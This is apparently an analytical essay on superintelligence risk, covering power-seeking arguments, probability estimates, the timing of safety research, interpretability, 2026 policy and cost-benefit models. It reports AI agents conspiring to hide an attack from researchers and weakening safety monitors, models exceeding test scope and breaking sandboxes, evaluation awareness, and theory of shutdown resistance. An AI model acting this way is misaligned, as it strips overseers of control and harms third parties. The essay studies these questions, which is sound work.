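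In the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that models' abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even rapid progress in laboratories might change the rest of the world slowly. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from the slower process by which people and institutions adapt. Factories, for example, took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign them around the new motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay for AI, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. In a later guide, they explained that "normal" does not mean mundane and that they expect large effects. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge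 a related doubt, that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

The argument is more persuasive about jobs and economic growth than about loss of control. An AI company can use AI in its own research without approval from customers or regulators, and adoption there is quick. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. A system could also escape control before most of the economy had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people would not give a system important powers until it had proved reliable in less important work. That caution protects people only if the system stays within the access they give it.

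### Why a superintelligence might seek power

The best-known argument that superintelligence would be dangerous starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means are useful for almost any end. Whatever an AI system is trying to do, money, influence and computing power will usually help, and it can't continue once someone has switched it off. It might therefore resist shutdown and seek power even if it doesn't hate people or want to rule them.

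The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built this idea into an argument with six premises about the period up to 2070. In 2021 he gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals | 65% |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
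| Alignment difficulty | Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Power-seeking | Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| Disempowerment | The problem will grow until humanity has lost power altogether | 40% |
| Catastrophe | This loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. The possibility premise is mainly about the arrival of such systems, and leaving it out gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe once they are feasible. None of the probabilities is extreme, and halving two of them cuts the product by three-quarters. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

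In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) challenges the support for the premises on alignment difficulty and power-seeking. He accepts that power would help with many goals, but denies that an agent will therefore pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that does seek some power need not seek enough to disempower humanity, just as most people want a salary without wanting to rule the world. For the argument to work, AI systems would have to want power so much, and care so little about the harm to people, that they would accept a permanent catastrophe to get it.

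Misalignment alone does not guarantee catastrophe. Thorstad points out that a system which valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned and harmless. The usual examples of worse cases involve crude instructions or very simple programs. In one, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whether it would do this, and it refused for the right moral reasons. In another, a simple program trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys instead, though any current chatbot can explain why that is a mistake.

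Some researchers have tried to prove the conclusion mathematically. The leading attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define the power of a situation *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\* is the total reward an agent can get from *s* by acting as well as possible, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values later rewards, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The first factor keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. They prove that, under most reward functions, situations that leave more options open have at least as much power as those that leave fewer.

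Shutdown leaves an agent no further options, so under most reward functions the agent does better by staying on. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and settle permanently in one of three other states. Of all the ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, only a quarter give shutdown the highest reward. In the other three-quarters, an agent that gives enough weight to future rewards does better by staying on.

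Thorstad raises three objections. The first is that resisting shutdown is not the same as seeking to disempower humanity. The theorem helps to explain why people might fail to stop an AI system that was already seeking catastrophic power, but it gives no reason to expect such a system. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents that resist shutdown would also gather resources at others' expense.

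His next objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. If Dreamland is bigger than the rest of the agent's world, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would go, developers have an easy fix. If they would not, the number of available states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the argument about shutdown is unconvincing for the same reason.

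Finally, Thorstad argues that counting the possible reward functions is little help in predicting which ones training will produce. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing can help her in one way and harm her in dozens, but this doesn't make harm likely, because people's upbringing makes some values far more probable than others. Training may do the same for AI.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, partly answers Thorstad's last objection. They consider only the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and show that the agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But they assume that training leaves many such goals possible and doesn't strongly favour the harmless ones, which is close to the point in dispute.

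A better reply is that the risk requires only *some* AI systems to seek catastrophic power, as in Carlsmith's premise, rather than a wide range of them. Companies may run millions of copies of many models, and a single system could do the damage if it were capable enough and nothing else could stop it. Thorstad's arguments make it less likely that any given system would seek such power, but an estimate of 5% or 10% already assumes that things will probably go well.

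Giving the right answer in a chat also doesn't show how an AI system will behave as an agent. A month after Thorstad's paper, hundreds of OpenAI's agents carried out a coordinated attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), the agents' task was to find a way to exploit a software flaw, and they worked out how to cooperate and conspired to hide what they had done from human researchers. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. These systems gained access and avoided oversight in pursuit of ordinary tasks, which is the milder behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts, and nothing suggests that they wanted to disempower humanity.

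Hinton's version of the argument is partly consistent with Thorstad's case. He said a moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that its users wanted a better world to live in. He still expects a much smarter system to take control much of the time, because control helps it get things done. On this view, the system understands what people want but gives it too little weight. Thorstad is right that nobody has proved this will happen, but his paper doesn't show that it is very unlikely.

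### What "10% to 20%" means

Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades. In September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific. He said that you would not get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing.

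Huang has a point about where the number came from. A bus company can estimate its crash rate from its records, but superintelligence has no reference class, meaning a set of past cases from which to estimate how often it ends in catastrophe. Hinton's figure expresses how likely he finds that outcome after weighing arguments like Carlsmith's. The bus comparison shows why a 10% risk would matter, but it isn't evidence that the risk is 10%.

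The same criticism applies to anyone who says the chance is practically zero, since that number has no reference class either. Hinton has made bad predictions. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, and hospitals still need radiologists. That is a reason to trust his dates less, but it is little evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence. Huang also has a financial interest in AI, though this doesn't make him wrong.

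Later events will hardly test Hinton's figure. If someone thinks the true chance of extinction is equally likely to be 10% or zero, and humanity then survives the period, their confidence that it was zero should rise only from 50% to about 53%, because survival was 90% likely even if the chance of extinction was 10%. Forecasters can earn trust on questions that resolve sooner, but nobody knows how well skill at predicting next year's benchmarks carries over to predicting extinction.

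The format in which people give their answer can also greatly change their estimate. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the institute on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage, but about 750,000 times lower when they were asked for a "1 in X" chance and given examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning. People find it hard to express very small chances as percentages, and 5% may sometimes mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

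Experts still disagree after debating the question at length. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people from opposite sides. Those concerned about AI gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. In a tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters gave AI about a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, with estimates ranging from under one in a million to 37%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

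LEAP's newest figures come closest to a probability of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports panel members' estimates of the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert put this at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The figures were 0.08%, 1% and 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. Most people would survive many of these catastrophes, so Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% for the end of humanity is well above the median expert's view, even in the faster scenario.

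Such figures also can't be compared without knowing the period each one covers. If the chance of catastrophe over ten years is 10%, and the yearly chance *p* is constant, then the chance of avoiding catastrophe for all ten years is (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.9, so *p* is about 1.05%. This is slightly more than 1% because each year's risk applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. Over thirty years, which fits Hinton's "coming decades" better, the same 10% is only about 0.35% a year.

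A constant yearly risk of catastrophe is unrealistic for superintelligence. The risk should be close to zero until superintelligence exists, then jump, and perhaps fall again if people learn to control it. In LEAP's faster scenario, the median answers imply a risk of about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 and about half that for the rest of the century.

### Is the risk still remote?

"Remote" can mean far away or unlikely, and the word is out of date in the first sense. Even LEAP's experts, whose timelines are long by current standards, in effect give AGI about a one-in-five chance by 2039. Superintelligence may take much longer than AGI, and AI's uneven results on real work are a good reason to doubt the earliest dates, but a government can't safely assume that it has decades.

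In the second sense, the answer depends on whose judgement you trust. The sceptics put the risk for the century at 0.12%, which can reasonably be called remote. At 5% or 10%, catastrophe is unlikely but not remote. Most of the gap between these estimates comes from different views of how a superintelligence would behave. The argument from instrumental convergence is too weak to show that catastrophe is the expected result. But given how AI agents have already behaved, it is strong enough that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe far below 1% once superintelligence exists should be able to explain what would stop it from seeking power.

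## Can useful work be done now on a danger that has not arrived?

The best-known argument against working on superintelligence now comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who built AI at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil with combating overpopulation on Mars. He said that people may colonise Mars hundreds of years from now, and pollution may then kill many of them, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he applied the comparison to "evil superintelligence" and pointed out that nobody had even landed on Mars.

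Ng thought dangerous AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, a timeline few forecasters would still accept. He also had an objection about method, which better forecasts don't resolve. He said human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and the danger was so distant that "I don't know how to productively work on that".

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell replied that when we should start depends on how long a solution takes to prepare as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin. Russell also rejected the Mars comparison, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies are putting huge resources into more capable AI. He compared this effort instead to a plan to send the human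 race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

LEAP's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. As a rough calculation, if preparation takes 13 years and starts now, there is about a 20% chance that AGI arrives before it is finished. Waiting until 2037 to start would double that chance, to about 40%.

Russell answers Ng's point about time better than his point about method. Astronomers would know the asteroid's path, and engineers could practise on a harmless one, as NASA did in 2022 when it crashed a probe into an asteroid to change its orbit. Travellers to Mars know that they will need air. In both comparisons people already understand the problem. Ng denied that this is true of AI, so the only good answer to him is an example of work that helps.

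### When early work is worth more

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to predict its likelihood, its form and what would help. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that a different kind was the problem, or that ordinary AI research would have produced the same solution anyway. Ord thought it plausible that doing specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of doing it later.

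Other kinds of work gain from an early start. A change of course does more good the sooner it comes, because less effort has gone in the wrong direction. People who train early can use their skills for longer. Recruiting can multiply the effort available. Ord suggested that an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later, until the movement has reached most of the people likely to join. Work also benefits from an early start when it has serial depth, meaning that each stage must be finished before the next begins, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Extra workers can't shorten such a sequence much. Ord was least certain about this factor because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

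When he wrote, the median estimate in a survey of 174 experts was an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He therefore recommended putting more effort into course setting, skills and growth over the next decade, then shifting towards research on specific risks in later decades. His first decade ended in 2024, so research on specific risks is now due even on this fairly patient schedule.

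The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt later gave Ord a reason to do some direct research even earlier, as a hedge. If the danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it, and each person's work will have mattered more. Suppose, with invented figures, that every doubling of the total work reduces the risk by the same amount. One more year of work is then worth an amount proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of person-years done by the time the danger arrives. Say there is a 10% chance of an early arrival, when *N* is 100, and a 90% chance of a late one, when *N* is 10,000. A year of work done now helps in both cases and is worth

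0.1 × 1/100 + 0.9 × 1/10,000 = 0.00109.

A year of work planned for after the early date helps only if the danger comes late, so it is worth 0.9 × 1/10,000 = 0.00009. Early work is worth about twelve times as much, enough to make up for a tenfold loss from nearsightedness. If the chance of an early arrival is only 1%, early work is worth twice as much, which does not make up for that loss, so waiting is better.

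How much to hedge therefore depends on dates that nobody knows. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan a portfolio of work that takes this uncertainty seriously.

### How the argument applies to AI

Nearsightedness is less of a problem than it was when Ng gave his interview. He noted that translation programs had read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. Researchers who then had to imagine a powerful AI system that misbehaved now have real cases to study. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that Claude models had acted against real computer systems without permission during security tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving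 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

In 2019 Russell warned about machines that pursue a fixed objective whatever the side effects, which resembles the narrow-task fault. His article does not cover motivated reasoning, which means arguing oneself towards a convenient conclusion. Someone who had prepared only for the danger he described would have been ready for part of what happened seven years later, and the next seven years could also bring faults that nobody is preparing for now.

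A course of action is hardest to change once many people depend on it, as the weapons talks in Geneva show. An AI company that wants to slow down will find it difficult if its rivals carry on, so it has to make arrangements beforehand. A letter to Washington raised this problem in July 2026. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the companies wanted the option to slow down at some point, with a third party's support, and that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause.

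The case for creating a field is weaker now that the field exists. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government all employ teams to test or study dangerous behaviour in AI, so someone who joins today is unlikely to have the hundredfold effect that Ord hoped for in 2014.

Serial depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another, matters more if AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites METR's estimate that AI is accelerating research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. At 1.9 times the old pace, ten years of progress would take a little over five. AI can speed up safety research too, which is an argument for waiting until better tools make the work easier. But people would then have to use AI systems to check AI systems before knowing whether they could trust the ones doing the checking.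 Some stages, such as negotiating a treaty or observing a released model for a year, also still take about as long as before.

### Are developers getting better at preventing misbehaviour?

In a test, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 attempts, affecting real people and organisations.

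Three months later, a successor did much better on a related measure. Anthropic put its models in a sandbox (a closed-off test environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for another recent model, Opus 5.5. The speed of this drop suggests that work on the fault can reduce it. Unlike the injury figures for driverless taxis, though, these percentages measure behaviour in a test rather than harm in the world.

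Progress has also been uneven. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1, which came between the two, as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. A rate of 3.1% would also be alarming in a system that performs millions of tasks, if the system behaved the same way outside the test.

Nobody can say whether it would, partly because Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic audited the model with tools that read its internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked a belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 (Cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). In a separate British test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

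The main complaint from cheema is that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The possible error is large. If a model behaves perfectly in the share *a* of scenarios where it suspects a test, but misbehaves at a rate *r* in the rest, the test will record a rate of (1 − *a*)*r*. If the recorded rate is 3.1% and *a* is 43%, then *r* is about 5.4%. If *a* is 96%, *r* is about 78%. These values of *a* come from other tests, and perfect behaviour under suspicion is an extreme assumption, so the calculation doesn't estimate what Mythos 5.2 would do. Suspicion could even make a model behave worse in tests, because it may take more liberties if it thinks nothing real is at stake.

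Anthropic nevertheless rates the risk of unsafe behaviour from Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes settings as low. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees, but says such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes".

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, and it could help replace these impressions with evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, into English. One copy of the model turns a list into a written description, and another copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to contain information about the model's state. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true as a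 human would read them, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. When they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents with the tool were also better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

Despite successes like this, some researchers have scaled back their goals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team had shifted its focus from fully understanding neural networks to research likely to improve safety within 18 months, because full understanding had proved difficult and the need for practical tools was growing. Developers have often caught problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing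 its reasoning down. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, according to Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Both changes weaken the hope that researchers will soon be able to read a model well enough to guarantee its safety. But the tools have found things that tests of behaviour missed, which supports the narrower claim that work done now can be useful.

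Some research remains ambitious. Many researchers believe that a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which would make its neurons impossible to read directly. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that in one much-studied image model this mixing came mostly from flaws in the design. Ordinary improvements raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to at least 99%. He calls his view a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to is far from enough to predict what the whole model will do.

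### What the policies of 2026 oblige anyone to do

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments covering AI in general, which is how the administration now uses the term "super intelligence". Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to hire auditors before there are any standards to audit against. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that misses a date breaks no law, though it risks its reputation and perhaps the government's goodwill. The dates still let outsiders see which companies have kept the agreement.

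The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bind companies if it became law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill raises a problem of timing much like Ord's. Legislators may act too late if they wait for superintelligence to exist, but to ban its precursors they have to define them now. The magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill is too broad. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

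About 400 scientists, including Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on 13 October. Constantin reports that they want a global body to write standards for containing AI models capable of hacking and to keep a record of failures. The letter is not binding, and if governments created the body, they would still have to decide whether to make its standards compulsory. Even without any power of enforcement, the record could let researchers check whether failure rates measured in tests match those in ordinary use, provided that companies reported their failures honestly.

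Britain has also avoided compulsion so far. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help companies develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but says the institute is not seeking to impose requirements.

In this year's clearest case of compulsion, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used an older power, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the administration's framework for testing models is officially voluntary. A government that wants to stop a release can evidently do so within days. That makes the problem look politically easier to solve than the stalled bill suggests, but blocking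 releases does little about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

### What would show that the work carries over

All the technical results come from systems that fall well short of superintelligence. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts that any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. Even so, *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) reports his view that improving the safety of earlier systems "would be enough to justify investment". This partly answers Ng, because those systems may do much of the work of building their successors. But it is an argument for making the next few models safer, and it leaves open whether the same methods would work on a superintelligence.

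Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other limitations, that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes. A sudden change would undermine any forecast based on a smooth trend.

Accurate predictions would be good evidence that the work carries over to more capable models. Before training such a model, a company could publish how often it expects the model to misbehave, in tests and in ordinary use, and then leave its safety methods unchanged. If the predictions held for several generations, people would have some reason to trust the methods on the next one. If misbehaviour jumped from 3% back to 39%, they would know that the earlier success was specific to the earlier model.

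Researchers could also train a hidden fault into a strong model, ask auditors who have only weaker AI tools to find it, and repeat the exercise with wider gaps in ability. If the auditors' success rate fell slowly as the gap grew, it would be reasonable to expect the methods to work somewhat beyond the range tested. If the rate dropped sharply at a certain gap, developers would know roughly where to stop relying on the methods. Planting the fault is important because finding no fault in an ordinary model is hard to interpret. Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but he warns that a failure to find any "tells us little".

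## How can a present danger be weighed against a remote and much larger one?

Better test results for an AI model and fewer injuries per million miles of driving are both progress, but nobody can compare them without a common unit, such as lives saved per million dollars. The basic calculation is a multiplication:

benefit of an effort = *P* × *S* × *f*

The expected loss is *P* × *S*, where *P* is the probability of the harm and *S* is its size. The effort removes a proportion *f* of the danger.

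All the numbers in this example are invented. Some kind of accident kills 50,000 people a year, and Effort A cuts those deaths by 1% for one year, which saves 500 lives. Effort B costs the same and cuts the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people by one part in 100,000. If that chance is 5%, the expected loss is 400 million lives and Effort B saves an expected 4,000, eight times as many as Effort A. But if the chance is only 0.01%, the expected loss is 800,000 lives and Effort B saves an expected 8.

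At a 5% chance, the two efforts are equally good if Effort B removes 1.25 parts per million of the danger. Effort A is better if Effort B removes only one part per million, and Effort B is better if it removes two, but no experiment could distinguish those two reductions. The table gives the expected lives Effort B saves under other assumptions. Effort A saves 500 in every case.

| Chance of catastrophe | B removes 1 part in 1,000,000 | B removes 1 part in 100,000 | B removes 1 part in 10,000 |
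|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 16,000 | 160,000 |
| 5% | 400 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.12% | About 10 | 96 | 960 |
| 0.01% | About 1 | 8 | 80 |

The ranking depends on the probability of catastrophe and the proportion of that risk removed, neither of which anyone has measured well. The top and third rows use the probabilities that worried experts and sceptics gave for this century, and the difference between them is enough to reverse the ranking in the middle column. The evidence on the proportion removed is even weaker, because researchers can't count the catastrophes that safety work has averted, whereas for Effort A they could at least count deaths before and after.

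### Estimating what a dollar achieves

People often estimate the proportion removed with the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a version in which the three factors multiply to give the good done by one more dollar:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

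The factors on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. For a catastrophe, importance comes from *P* × *S*, and *f* is the product of tractability, neglectedness and the number of dollars spent.

If Effort B costs $1 million and the world already spends $200 million on the same danger, Effort B adds 0.5% to total spending. It can then remove one part in 100,000 of the danger only if each 1% of extra spending removes 0.002% of it. If the world already spends $2 billion and tractability is the same, Effort B removes only one part in a million. It then saves 400 expected lives instead of 4,000 and falls behind Effort A, although the danger is as large and as likely as before.

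According to 80,000 Hours, tractability is typically the hardest factor to score because it requires anticipating the future. Neglectedness is also easy to get wrong. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to errors in these rough estimates, warns against defining a problem broadly when judging its importance and narrowly when counting the effort it receives. For example, someone might judge the importance of the whole danger from superintelligence but count only researchers whose job titles mention AI safety. That count would leave out security engineers who make it harder for a model to escape its test environment, so the next dollar would look more valuable than it is.

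The same guide warns about dangers that extra money can reduce only up to a point. It gives the example of rogue AI agents, whose risk no amount of technical alignment research could bring to roughly zero. It recommends the framework for narrow problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes, and more caution as problems become broader or more speculative. Car crashes and superintelligence are very different problems, so a better test is to describe what the next million dollars would buy, such as three researchers for a year, and estimate the effect.

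### Harm that comes later

Effort A saves lives this year, while the catastrophe that Effort B might prevent could be decades away. Governments usually discount later benefits, reducing their value by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency uses 2% and 3%, and the White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to use 3% and 7%.

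If the catastrophe is 30 years away, a 3% discount rate reduces Effort B's 4,000 expected lives to the equivalent of about 1,650 today. A 7% rate reduces them to about 525, barely more than Effort A's 500. Effort A has the higher discounted total if the catastrophe is at least 31 years away at 7%, or more than about 70 years away at 3%. The date of superintelligence therefore affects the comparison much more at 7% than at 3%.

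Officials give two reasons for discounting. The first is that a dollar invested today could pay for more than a dollar's worth of safety later. This is a good reason to postpone spending that can wait, but a weak reason to neglect work with a deadline. The second is that people prefer benefits sooner. That preference may be a fair guide to how someone spends their own money, but it is harder to defend when the people choosing are not the people at risk. A child born in 2026 will be 30 when the catastrophe comes, and the government's preference for earlier benefits would not make her death any less bad.

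### What is safety worth to people alive today?

An existential catastrophe would kill people and prevent the births of everyone who might have lived after them. Longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often treat the second loss as far larger than the first. Many other people don't consider it a loss, since someone who never exists is not deprived of anything.

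Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, try to argue for prevention without settling this dispute. They think the longtermist argument goes too far, because it would require policies that voters would never accept. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents would live permanently cut off from the world, ready to rebuild it after a catastrophe.

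"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis and defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. From Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, it derives a combined risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% per decade if the rate is constant. An American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

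They then consider a ten-year programme costing less than $400 billion, which they expect to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save an expected 181,500 American lives. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $7 million or more, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. At $7 million each, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. About 80% of that benefit, $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if future generations are left out.

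Their assumptions about money are cautious. The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which they defend by saying the programme would plausibly prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. Their best guess is five times higher, but both figures are judgements. For Americans alive today, the programme breaks even at just under 0.08 points, so the margin is small if the cautious figure is right.

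Shulman and Thornley's argument is also mainly about pandemics. Of the roughly $320 billion in spending they itemise, at most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. Ord's estimate implies a risk from AI of about 1% per decade, so the spending would have to remove about 1/700 of that risk. A reduction that small sounds achievable, but nobody has shown that the spending would produce it.

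In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers only AI. He mentions how people might feel about an alien spaceship approaching Earth, but his calculation starts from the value of a life used in US policy, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

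In his model, a typical person chooses each year between consumption and safety, and the danger arrives once, at the end of a period of *T* years. If people spend a share *x* of their income on safety, the chance of extinction is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*).

δ₀ is the chance if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of the danger that money can remove at all, and α sets how fast spending removes that fraction. Jones starts with a 1% chance, a ten-year period, and half of the danger removable. He assumes that a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. He gives future generations no value. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

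| Change to Jones's starting assumptions | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Chance of extinction is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the danger is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates four-fifths of it | 12.5% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts, equal in size to today's population | 29.5% |

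Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random, including chances of extinction between zero and 2%. The average best spending was 8.1% of GDP, but in 33.1% of the runs it was zero. Spending nothing is best when the danger is small and money does little to reduce it. His approximate condition for this is

(fraction of the removable danger that a year's GDP eliminates) × *T* × (what people would pay to be rid of the removable danger, in years of GDP) < 1.

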